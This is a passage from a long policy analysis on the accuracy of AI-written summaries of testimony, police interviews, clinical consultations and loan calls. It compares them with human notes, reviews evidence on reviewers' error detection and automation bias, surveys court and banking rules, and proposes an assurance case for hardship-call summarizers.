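The closest legal equivalent is the prototype that Farzi and colleagues described in January 2026, which checks a summary against a list of facts with page and line references. It shows the lawyer which facts are missing or only partly covered, rather than issuing a pass or a fail. Clicking on a reference opens the passage. The lawyer decides which facts to add and makes the changes.

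The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same deposition. It highlights shared facts in green and facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow, and it lists the facts missing from both. The list is the most valuable part, because a lawyer could not discover those omissions by reading only the two summaries.

Its main weakness is that it doesn't rank the missing facts. A readable summary of a long deposition has to leave out most of what the witness said, so the list could be very long and mostly irrelevant. A lawyer might have to scroll past the witness's job history and parking arrangements to find the missing repayment. Farzi and colleagues hope to let users mark facts as vital, and Fox and colleagues' results suggest this would make a large difference.

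The prototype uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for its checks, so a newer model would probably do them better. Farzi and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a user study. It is unclear whether lawyers who use the prototype find more omissions, or whether a long list of facts with exact references makes them less likely to check the transcript for facts missing from the list.

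## Do people catch the errors, and are their own notes better?

Courts and lenders usually rely on a person to approve a summary, whether or not software has checked it. People also wrote most of the notes that AI summaries are replacing, and those notes had many errors. So the fair comparison is between an AI summary and what a clerk, officer or call agent would have written.

### What investigators leave out

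*Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared investigators' notes with audio recordings of 20 interviews with alleged victims of child abuse in Israel. The supposedly verbatim notes left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the interviewers said.

The missing questions matter because a detail that a child volunteers is usually stronger evidence than one the child confirms. The notes linked only 44% of the children's details to the right kind of question and tended to make the questions look more open than they were. "Customer offered £250" in Ms Hall's file is a similar mistake, because the agent had suggested the payment.

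*From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 recorded police interviews in England and Wales, mostly about thefts, with the officers' handwritten statements. Every statement contained errors, but the witnesses had signed them all as accurate.

Across the 15 cases, the witnesses gave about 3,100 details in total. The officers left out 17% of them and got another 7% wrong. They also added 252 details that the witnesses hadn't mentioned, 105 of them in a single statement. One statement omitted only two details, while another omitted 43 and kept just 16 intact. Interviewer skill may explain some of this variation, since *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements* (2022), a study of mock witnesses, found more inaccuracies when the interviewer was less skilled.

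Some of the changes made witnesses look more useful than they were. In the written version, a witness who "couldn't hear what was being said" recalled the conversation. An officer added "There were no obstructions to my view" to one statement, and the remark "I didn't actually see any damage" was left out of the written evidence. Milne and colleagues suggest that officers may edit accounts to fit their idea of a good statement. People, like software, also sometimes reverse a speaker's meaning. The Independent reported that a police inspector, McLean, found four occasions when officers wrote the opposite of what a witness was saying.

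The recordings Milne and colleagues used are more than 20 years old, and 15 cases is a small sample. But the officers knew they were recording themselves, so they may have taken more care than usual.

Police notes can be accurate and still omit most of an interview. Hyman Gregory, Schreiber Compo and colleagues (2011) examined notes that 13 American investigators took of a mock witness interview. The notes were about 98% accurate but omitted 68% of the information. According to Milne and colleagues, 40% of the omitted information was relevant to the crime. GPT-4o's meeting summaries in Zhou and colleagues' test showed almost the same combination of high accuracy and many omissions.

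### What court reporters mishear

A verbatim transcript should avoid these omissions, but its accuracy depends on who is speaking. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested Philadelphia court reporters on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. According to Jones and Kalbfeld's online account, 27 reporters, a third of the city's official pool, each transcribed 83 sentences read by native speakers. The reporters heard every sentence twice and said the audio was better than they were used to in court.

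The reporters needed 95% accuracy for their certificates. They got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. One reporter heard "He don't be in that neighborhood", meaning that he isn't usually there, and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". If an alibi witness had said it, that error would have removed the alibi from the court record.

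The researchers also asked the reporters to paraphrase what they heard, which is closer to summarizing. The reporters paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly. Sometimes they transcribed every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence.

The error rate in ordinary testimony is probably lower, because the researchers chose sentences with features of the dialect and played them without context. But the study shows that human mistakes can fall repeatedly on the same group of people rather than evening out over many cases. It didn't test speech recognizers on the same sentences, so it doesn't show whether replacing court reporters with software would help or hurt those speakers.

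### Are AI summaries better than the notes they replace?

Doctors' notes have been a common standard for judging AI notes. Fox and colleagues used a language model to compare 98 notes by clinicians, drawn from two public collections, with the consultation transcripts. All 98 contained at least one discrepancy that could change how someone understood or treated the patient. The notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

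The 100% figure needs some caution because a single model did the auditing to a strict standard, and the clinicians in one collection had kept their notes short on purpose. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues found verified failures in only 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial AI products. That doesn't show that the products beat the clinicians, because the researchers counted errors differently. In that study, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on the review instructions.

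Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transcripts*, made a better comparison by giving people and software the same 13 telephone conversations, each about five minutes long, and scoring their summaries the same way. They pooled the summaries of each conversation, had a language model list up to 30 key facts from the pool, and measured the share of those facts that each summary contained.

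| Who wrote the summary | Working from | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Audio | 19% |
| One person | Transcript | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | Transcript | 30% |
| GPT-4o | Transcript | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript | 64% |

People working from audio wrote summaries about half as long as those working from transcripts, which explains much of the gap between the two groups. Length doesn't explain GPT-4o's lead, since its summaries were only slightly longer than the transcript-based human ones. The scoring may favour language models, because a model chose the key facts. The scoring also had no penalty for false statements. The conversations were casual chats rather than negotiations over a debt.

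Still, the people in this study could replay the audio and had no other task. A call agent has to take notes while talking to the borrower and working out a payment plan. A good current model's summary would probably be more complete than the agent's note, but the evidence is too mixed to say which would be more faithful.

But software can record only what it receives. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that AI notes were generally longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptoms, partly because the doctors hadn't described their physical examinations aloud. The AI notes still recorded fewer symptoms after the doctors added to them by hand. In court, a summarizer working from audio would likewise miss a witness who nodded or pointed at the defendant.

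Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* said that AI notes helped them recall details they wouldn't have written down themselves. That helps if the details are right, but the clinician may have no other note to check them against.

### How many errors do reviewers find?

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the best-known experiment, by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. By comparison, the doubts some asylum caseworkers expressed about their AI summaries seem healthy.

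Fox and colleagues collected other published results, which allow a rough comparison between omissions and false statements. A dash means they give no figure.

| Reviewers and material | Omissions found | False statements found |
|---|---|---|
| Biro's physicians, AI-drafted replies | A quarter to a third | A quarter to a third |
| Clinicians, medical summaries with the source beside them | 50% | – |
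| Twelve radiologists, reports with missing words | 62% on average, from 42% to 92% | – |

The radiologists had the easiest task, because a missing word can leave a visibly broken sentence. Readers of a loan record would get no such clue if it left out a promise to waive a late fee. Even the clinicians who had the source beside them found only half of the omissions, and Fox and colleagues consider that figure optimistic.

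In another test, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained a false statement. One judged 81% of the texts correctly and the other 69%. These scores include texts correctly judged to have no false statement, so they don't show what share of the errors the physicians found.

The physicians in Biro's study were about as likely to catch omissions as false statements, whereas LLM judges are much worse at catching omissions. The study had only four faulty drafts, so one unusually hard error could have changed the result. But if the pattern holds, a lender that already uses software to look for false statements should have its staff concentrate on omissions.

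All these reviewers were medical professionals, and the physicians in Biro's study were checking replies, not records of conversations. A court clerk might catch more errors in a short hearing note, or fewer in a long one. Given these results, we can't assume that a competent professional will notice most errors, but we also can't use them to estimate how many errors court or bank staff would catch.

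### Why do careful people miss them?

People learn to trust output that is mostly correct. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

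When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. They made these errors even though they all had the mammogram in front of them, much as a caseworker has the transcript.

The effect may be smaller for summaries, because comparing £250 with £215 takes no judgement, unlike reading a mammogram. But the reviewer still has to think to compare them. Errors may also be rarer in summaries than in the experiment, which would give the reviewer more time to build up trust before encountering one.

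Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot in which 94.7% of AI notes were free of serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% without edits. The unedited notes may all have been fine. But at that error rate, a reviewer reads about 18 notes without serious errors for every one with them, and it is hard to stay careful through that many.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure all increase automation bias, which organizations can reduce but not reliably remove. Two minutes is too short to replay most calls, but spending even that long checking each of the eight million call summaries that Barclays reported would take about 267,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 150 full-time staff.

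Linking each statement to the transcript would help with some errors. An agent who clicks on "£250" and sees "two-fifteen" can correct the amount in seconds, if the speech recognizer transcribed it correctly. To reveal omissions, the links have to start from the facts in the transcript, as they do in Farzi and colleagues' prototype. None of the experiments above compared review with and without links, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

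Reviewers can also look for specific errors instead of reading for general sense. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* suggests checking AI drafts for predictable problems, such as words attributed to the wrong speaker or a statement left in after the speaker corrected it. For a payment call, reviewers would check who proposed the amount and whether anyone changed it later. This is sensible advice, though the review doesn't show how many more errors people find by following it.

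### The agent, a later reader or the borrower?

Ms Hall's agent could check the note because he was on the call, but he may not catch every error. Milne and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to remember the gist of a conversation rather than the words. They also cite a study in which people who had to listen, judge the answers and think of further questions made more mistakes about what a witness had said than people who only listened. So even if the agent noticed that "has not paid" was wrong, he might well miss the difference between £215 and £250. He may also prefer not to restore a promise he had no authority to make.

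People are not very good at improving their own summaries either. In Chaparala and colleagues' study, people who had summarized a transcript could revise their summaries after hearing the audio. They changed almost nothing, and the summaries still contained 38% of the key facts. When somebody else edited the transcript-based summaries using only the transcript, the share rose to 44%.

A second person made a much bigger difference to summaries written from audio, raising the share from 19% to 41%. After four rounds of editing, each by a new person, the share reached 48%, close to GPT-4o's 51%, but few lenders would pay four people to edit a call note. Oddly, editors who had both the audio and the transcript raised the share only to 26%, which suggests the results from 13 conversations are rather noisy.

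A later reader, such as a caseworker or judge, has a fresh perspective but usually reads the summary to decide the case rather than to check its accuracy. They may open the transcript only if something looks wrong.

People can miss errors in records of their own words, even though they know what they meant and often have the most to lose. All 15 witnesses in Milne and colleagues' study signed faulty statements. Milne and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sagana and colleagues (2017) in which witnesses failed to detect changes researchers secretly made to their statements.

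Speakers can catch more errors when someone asks them about a particular fact. Reeds Solicitors' *When Police Interview Summaries Are Wrong* describes Robert, a suspect whose lawyer remarked that he apparently hadn't told the police about being threatened. Robert said that he had, and listed other details missing from the officer's summary. The lawyer obtained the recording, which showed that the summary had left out or misreported significant parts of his account. This is one law firm's anecdote, but unlike the witnesses, Robert had a lawyer who knew which omission mattered and a recording to check the summary against.

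Ms Hall might approve a paragraph of notes without reading it closely. If the agent instead asked, "You'll pay £250 on 15 March, and we haven't agreed to waive any fees. Is that right?" she would probably object to both points. The question takes a few seconds and needs no transcript. It works best during the call, before a wrong written account can distort her memory. Milne and colleagues see the same danger for witnesses who reread their statements before a trial.

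A borrower may also want to change an accurate record, for instance to remove an admission that she owes a fee. Her correction is therefore evidence of an error but not proof, and someone has to check the recording to settle any dispute.

### What is a signature worth?

The experiments give little reason to expect that people who sign off on AI summaries will catch most of the serious errors. Organizations that use these summaries often point out that a person approves the text or makes the final decision, but this makes the tool safe only if that person catches most of those errors.

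Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 summaries omit an important fact, and staff catch a third of them, which is near the top of the range for Biro's physicians. That leaves 67 incomplete summaries, all signed. If software first found 37 of the 100, as the better detector might, and staff caught a third of the remaining 63, then 42 would still get through. This assumes staff would read a summary as carefully after software had passed it, which the mammogram experiment makes doubtful.

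Signatures do have some value because they identify a person who can answer questions. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, the lawyer exposed the false certificate by contacting the transcriber named on it. But an agent who approves dozens of call notes a day is unlikely to remember one a year later, and can say only that it must have looked right at the time.

Milne and colleagues propose recording police interviews on video as a remedy for bad written statements. Similarly, a lender that keeps the audio of its conversations can correct a bad note, whether an agent or a language model wrote it. If the lender deletes the audio once an agent has approved the summary, the agent's signature is the only evidence left that the summary is right.

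## What do current rules require of AI tools that write these records?

Most court rules on AI make the person who uses or signs the text responsible for it, and set no standard for the software. A supplier doesn't have to show a court in England, Nova Scotia or California how many facts its summarizer loses. American bank regulators left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance on models. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties, but they don't take effect until December 2027, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether those duties apply to summarizers.

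### Read the underlying documents, if there are any

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges, their clerks and other support staff. It lists summarizing large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI if the user takes care to ensure the summary is accurate. It says AI output may be "incomplete" and requires judges always to read the underlying documents.

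A judge who reads a whole witness statement has a fair chance of noticing what a summary left out. But oral testimony leaves no written record to compare with a summary until somebody transcribes it. If software produced a note of a three-day hearing and the court kept neither audio nor transcript, the judge could check the note only against memory and any handwritten notes. The guidance treats transcribing and summarizing meetings as administrative work, and leaves open whether a hearing note counts as administrative work too. A hearing note should not count as administrative work if the judge later uses it to find facts.

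Judges in England and Wales also don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so the parties may never learn that an AI note existed.

Lawyers may also use AI before the hearing. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has been considering whether lawyers need rules on using it to prepare court documents such as witness statements. A statement normally stands as the witness's main evidence, so omissions matter a great deal. If software condenses an interview into a draft and leaves out a repayment, the witness may sign a statement that never mentions it. Existing rules require the statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable, which is hard to reconcile with a paraphrase by a language model.

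### Quebec separates describing from selecting

The chief judges of Quebec's four courts signed joint guidelines, the Court of Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on 31 August 2026. A judge who uses AI to summarize testimony must check the summary against the judge's own notes, the recording or the transcript. The guidelines also offer an explanation of what makes a summary strictly descriptive. The software may make a "descriptive selection", which reports who said what and in what order, in a form that a reader can check against the source. Only the judge may make a "normative selection", deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

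This rule comes closer to addressing omissions than any other court rule discussed here, but it is hard to apply because leaving anything out involves some judgement of relevance. Software that is not allowed to make that judgement can safely remove little more than repetition and filler. A judge could avoid this problem by choosing the subject first, for instance by asking for everything the witness said about repayments, with references to the transcript. The guidelines already allow something similar, a chronology of facts that the judge has identified.

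In practice, judges can make little use of this permission. They shouldn't give an AI tool their notes on a current case, or any confidential or identifying information. The guidelines also advise against submitting recordings for now, because no Quebec court has evaluated a tool for processing them. That leaves testimony with the identifying details removed, and removing them might take longer than reading the testimony. The guidelines acknowledge that checking the tool's output can cancel out the time saved, as the Summit County sheriff's office found with police reports.

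An optional checklist for judges includes whether they formed their own analysis before looking at the AI's output. This is a sensible precaution against being steered by a summary. Asylum caseworkers in Britain, however, can read the summary first.

There is little evidence yet on how well such rules work. Quebec's Superior Court let 22 judges use Microsoft's AI tools from December 2025 to March 2026. Mach reports that the court documented fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions. But the judges mostly used the tools to revise and translate text, and a count of hallucinations doesn't include omissions.

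### Who is responsible for completeness?

The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Proceedings* is unusual because it mentions completeness. It makes lawyers and litigants responsible for the "content, completeness, and accuracy" of everything they submit. On a literal reading, a lawyer who files an AI summary that omits the most damaging answer in a deposition has failed in that duty.

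The court was probably thinking mainly of invented case citations, since it also tells people in the notice to use established legal databases. The notice applies only to what the parties submit, not to the court's own software. Nova Scotia's courts have endorsed the Canadian Judicial Council's national guidelines for judges. Mach reports that the Court of Appeal has permanently adopted AI case summaries since its pilot. These summaries carry less risk than summaries of testimony because anyone can compare them with the published judgment.

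California has a binding rule for court staff. Rule 10.430, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. Sawicki (2026), in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, found that most of the state's 58 superior courts had decided to allow generative AI.

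Under each policy, people who create or use AI material must take reasonable steps to verify its accuracy and to correct any "erroneous or hallucinated output". A summary that omits a repayment is arguably erroneous. But the policies don't require anyone to check that the summary includes the transcript's important facts, so a clerk might think it is enough to check the facts that are in the summary.

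The duty to disclose AI use is even narrower. It applies only when a court gives the public a work that consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one sentence of an AI summary, or keeps the summary in an internal file, doesn't have to tell anyone. A separate standard for judges deciding cases gives similar advice on accuracy, but it uses "should" where the rule uses "must", and it advises judges only to consider disclosure.

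### California keeps the first draft

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663, gives defendants more information about how a police report was written. A report written even partly by AI must include a notice that discloses this and names the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The police force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which footage it drew on.

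Suppose a witness says on camera that she "might have seen" a knife, but the final report records that she saw one. If the first draft contains the same error, the software probably made it and the officer missed it. If the draft has "might have seen", the officer changed it. The defence can then question the officer about missing the error or about changing the wording, whichever happened.

The first draft is less useful for finding omissions. If the software left out the knife, both versions will omit it, and only the footage will show that she mentioned it. The section requires the force to identify the footage but not to keep it, although other rules may require that. The officer's signature doesn't help either, because by signing, the officer vouches for the facts in the report but not for their completeness.

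The law also covers only software that drafts report narratives from vehicle or body cameras, or that rewrites an officer's dictation. A tool that summarizes recorded police station interviews for prosecutors could fall outside it.

### Certified transcripts, uncertified summaries

Older rules on certification cover transcripts. U.S. federal courts presume that a certified transcript is correct unless someone shows otherwise. The officer who records a deposition must certify that it accurately records the testimony. A transcript is supposed to contain every word, so any omission is an error, and the certificate names the person responsible.

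The person who certifies a transcript can start from a machine's draft, and the court in *Williams* expected them to proofread it. No comparable certificate exists for a summary, and one would be difficult to write because the signer would have to vouch for a judgement about what was important.

### Would the proposed US evidence rule cover a summary?

Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, as the U.S. Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted it in May, a party that offers AI output as evidence would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. The party would ordinarily need an expert witness, but in exceptional cases the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

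The committee's draft note lists questions for the judge to consider: whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and what it deletes, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. A lender that offered a summary of a hardship call as evidence would struggle to answer the first question if its supplier had tested the software only on restaurant bookings.

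But the rule would rarely apply to summaries, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A call agent who tells a court what a borrower said is an ordinary witness, so a machine's summary of the same call would probably fall outside the rule. The case for applying the rule would be stronger if the software drew a conclusion, for example that the borrower had understood the terms.

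Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. On 7 May the committee decided to hear from technology experts before putting the new draft out for public comment, so the rule is more than three years away at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needs the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the project.

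Courts can usually admit a lender's call notes as business records, an exception to the ban on hearsay. The lender has to show that it made the notes promptly and as a regular practice. The borrower then has to show that the notes are untrustworthy, which is difficult without a recording of the call.

### Is a note-writing tool a "model"?

Bank regulators worry about *model risk*, the chance that a bank loses money or makes a bad decision because a model is wrong or misused. From 2011 the main American guidance was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7, which defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score fits that definition, but on a strict reading a call summary doesn't because it is text, even though a language model calculates probabilities to choose each word. A cautious bank could still have treated the summarizing software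 as a model, because a note such as "will pay $250" gives staff a number to act on.

If it did, the bank would check whether the tool's design suited its purpose, monitor the tool in use, and compare its output with what happened. Borrowers need that last check, which for a call summarizer would mean comparing its notes with recordings of the calls.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April. It explicitly excludes generative AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

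Suppose a bank uses a conventional model to estimate the probability that a caller is in financial difficulty, and a language model to write the note of the call. The guidance covers the estimate but not the note, although an error in either could keep a borrower from getting the help she asked for.

The guidance puts little pressure on banks, even for the models it covers. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance doesn't cover mortgage companies that aren't banks, such as Rocket. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), so the gap may not be permanent. Lenders also still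 have their other duties, so a servicer that loses a borrower's application because of a bad summary has still broken the servicing rules.

British banks have less room to argue that a summarizer isn't a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has principles on model risk that took effect in May 2024. Their definition of a model is broader and includes qualitative output. A language model applies statistical techniques to input data and produces text, which seems to satisfy the definition. The principles apply to banks, including Barclays and NatWest, that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

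A bank that accepted this reading would list the summarizer in its inventory of models, rate its importance, have someone independent of its developers validate it, and monitor it afterwards. But the depth of the validation depends on the rating, so the bank could rate the tool unimportant because agents make the decisions, and then check very little. It could also test only whether the notes are faithful, and Ms Ortiz's two-line note would pass that test.

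### Does the EU AI Act cover summarizers?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both suppliers and users, and reserves the heaviest for "high-risk" systems. High-risk uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* explains. They also include helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts. Helping authorities examine asylum claims is high-risk too, but the Home Office's tool is outside EU law.

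These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. The delay is meant to give time for the necessary standards and support measures, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). For now, a European court or lender can use a summarizer without meeting the high-risk requirements, even if it counts as high-risk.

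The dispute over that line is mostly about an exemption. A system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act applies this exemption to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, or a task that only prepares for an assessment.

A supplier would argue that summarizing is preparatory because the software leaves it to an underwriter to score the applicant and to a judge to decide which witness to believe. The Act's preamble supports this argument, since it lists text and speech processing for handling files among its examples of preparatory work. It also excludes purely ancillary administrative work in courts from the high-risk category.

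The opposing argument is that whoever selects the facts influences the decision. A judge who read only PEGASUS's summary of the dispute over 190,000 would have had no reason to deduct the borrower's payments. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in a 2023 data protection case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated scores and banks decided on the loans, but the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a different law, and a score is closer to a decision than a summary is, but it shows that European judges consider how much the decision-maker relies on a tool's output.

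The main question is whether a preparatory task is exempt automatically or only when it also leaves the outcome unaffected. The second, narrower reading seems better, although the list of exempt tasks is worded in the supplier's favour. An automatic exemption would cover almost any tool that stopped one step short of the decision, which would defeat the purpose of regulating tools that merely assist a judge. Under the narrower reading, software that indexes a transcript and links to each passage would normally be exempt, but software that writes the only account of an applicant's income that the underwriter reads would not.

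The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which includes automatically assessing their finances or reliability. A summarizer would probably lose the exemption if it added "likely to miss payments" to an application note.

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, judged from the supplier's advertising as well as its manual. A supplier might also try to stay off the list by stating in its manual that nobody should use the summaries for credit decisions, but advertising faster lending decisions would undermine that disclaimer. A lender that ignored an honest disclaimer and used the tool for credit decisions would take on the supplier's duties.

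Many loan conversations would fall outside the creditworthiness entry in any case, because it fits an application for a new loan much better than a call about an existing one. A European borrower in Ms Ortiz's position might argue that her lender was assessing what she could afford when it considered a repayment plan. It would be much harder to argue that the entry covers a note about a disputed fee or a promise to send forms, although losing such a note could do as much damage.

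If a summarizer is high-risk, its supplier will have to manage its risks, build in logging and human oversight, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The supplier will also have to help users stay aware of automation bias. Courts and lenders will have to tell people that they use such a system to help make decisions about them. Asylum applicants in Britain are not currently told this.

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure it for a summary. A supplier might therefore state only a faithfulness score. The EU's pending technical standards could require a separate figure for completeness.

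### The rules compared

| Rule | Tool covered | What it demands | Does it address omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance, England and Wales | Any AI that judges or their staff use | Check accuracy; read the underlying documents | Partly: warns of incomplete output |
| Court of Québec joint guidelines | Generative AI that judges use | Descriptive summaries only; check against the source | Partly: only judges may decide relevance |
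| Nova Scotia Court of Appeal notice | AI that parties use for submissions | Responsibility for content, completeness and accuracy | Yes, but only in parties' submissions |
| Judicial Council of California rule 10.430 | Generative AI in courts, except for judges' decisions | Reasonable steps to verify and correct | Not expressly |
| California Penal Code section 13663 | AI that drafts police reports | Disclosure, signature, first draft, audit trail | No, though the trail leads to the footage |
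| Proposed US Rule 707 (not in force) | AI output equivalent to expert testimony | Proof of reliability; notice to the other side | Only as part of reliability |
| Federal Reserve guidance of 2026 | Banks' models, except generative AI | Risk-based validation and monitoring | No: excludes AI summarizers |
| UK model risk principles | Large banks' models, probably including summarizers | Inventory, independent validation, monitoring | Only if the bank tests for them |
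| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk systems, arguably including some summarizers | Risk management, logs, stated accuracy, human oversight | Not expressly |

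## What should a summarizer have to prove before its output enters a record?

None of these rules specifies how many promises or payments a summarizer may omit before its notes are unfit for borrowers' files. To set that limit, a lender has to decide what the notes are for, which errors would do harm, and how much evidence would show that those errors are rare. Safety engineers set out this reasoning in an *assurance case*. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator that is now under review, describes its main parts. A *claim* states a property the system should have, *evidence* is the test results and documents that bear on it, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

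A supplier can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. It might promise accurate notes and report a score of 96%, but if that score measures faithfulness in summaries of restaurant bookings, it gives little reason to think the notes will keep a borrower's request for help.

### One claim about one kind of call

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability as dependable performance of a stated function, over a stated period and under stated conditions. A claim about call notes should therefore name the calls. Hardship calls, in which borrowers say they are having trouble paying, are a good test case because a wrong note can cost someone her home. Lenders don't publish assurance cases for these notes, so the following claim is a proposal:

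> When this version of the summarizer writes notes on recorded hardship calls, fewer than 1 note in 1,000 omits a critical fact and fewer than 1 in 1,000 contains a critical false statement. Both limits hold for every group of callers tested.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is illustrative. The limits apply to the software's draft, before an agent corrects it, because reviewers miss many errors. The limits are separate because a supplier could meet a combined limit by shortening the notes, which removes facts along with false statements.

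The closest published guidance comes from health care, where "ambient scribes" turn consultations into clinical notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers safety and monitoring, and its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* covers recordings and patients' rights. Neither sets a maximum error rate. The table separates what NHS England asks for or allows from what the proposal adds.

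| Subject | Published health guidance | Proposed for hardship calls |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Safety case and hazard log | List of critical facts, agreed with practitioners |
| Accuracy | Supplier's evidence on errors and omissions | Separate limits for omissions and false statements, tested on real calls |
| Different speakers | Confirmation that the product works with different accents | Separate results by accent, first language, interpreter use and line quality |
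| Benefit | Evidence of real-world benefit | Comparison with agents' own notes |
| Monitoring | Audits, with data analysed independently of the maker | 250 random recordings a month, and new tests when the model changes |
| Recordings | Deletion allowed after sign-off, unless monitoring needs them | Kept until the time for disputes has passed |
| People recorded | Told about the tool; can object and ask for corrections | Borrower receives the critical facts after the call |

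### Which facts are critical?

A summarizer would need more than a list of key phrases to recognize a hardship notice, because Australian borrowers don't have to use any particular words to give one, according to ASIC's *Hardship, hard to get help* (2024), a review of ten large home lenders. In one call, a customer back from maternity leave said they were earning less, had missed repayments and couldn't clear $400 of arrears. They asked whether fixing the interest rate would help, and the agent explained how to request a fixed rate in the bank's app. The customer submitted a hardship notice online about two months later. The summary "Customer asked about fixing rate, directed to app" would have been faithful to the call but would have left out the most important fact, that the customer was in financial difficulty.

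The people who deal with the consequences should therefore draw up the list: hardship staff, complaint handlers, debt advisers and lawyers who act for borrowers. They also need to grade each fact by what happens if the note gets it wrong. Fox and colleagues used three grades for medical facts, which could be adapted to loans like this:

| Grade | If the note omits or changes the fact | Examples |
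|---|---|---|
| Critical | The borrower could lose a legal protection, her home or money she can't easily recover | She can't pay; her new income; the agreed amount and date; a promise by the agent |
| Supporting | The error matters, but another record should reveal it | She paid in April, as the ledger shows |
| Peripheral | Nothing is likely to change | Her dog was barking |

Written definitions make error grades fairly repeatable. A clinician not involved in Fox and colleagues' research used their definitions to grade 12 errors, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

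A language model can then list the facts in each test call. When Fox and colleagues tried this on consultations they had written themselves, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had included. A lender could check its own model by having experienced staff listen to, say, 100 calls and list the facts in each.

The list should also include what a note must not invent. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The equivalent in a loan file would be "Agent explained hardship options" after a call in which the agent never mentioned them, and that entry could defeat the borrower's later complaint.

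### Testing on the lender's own calls

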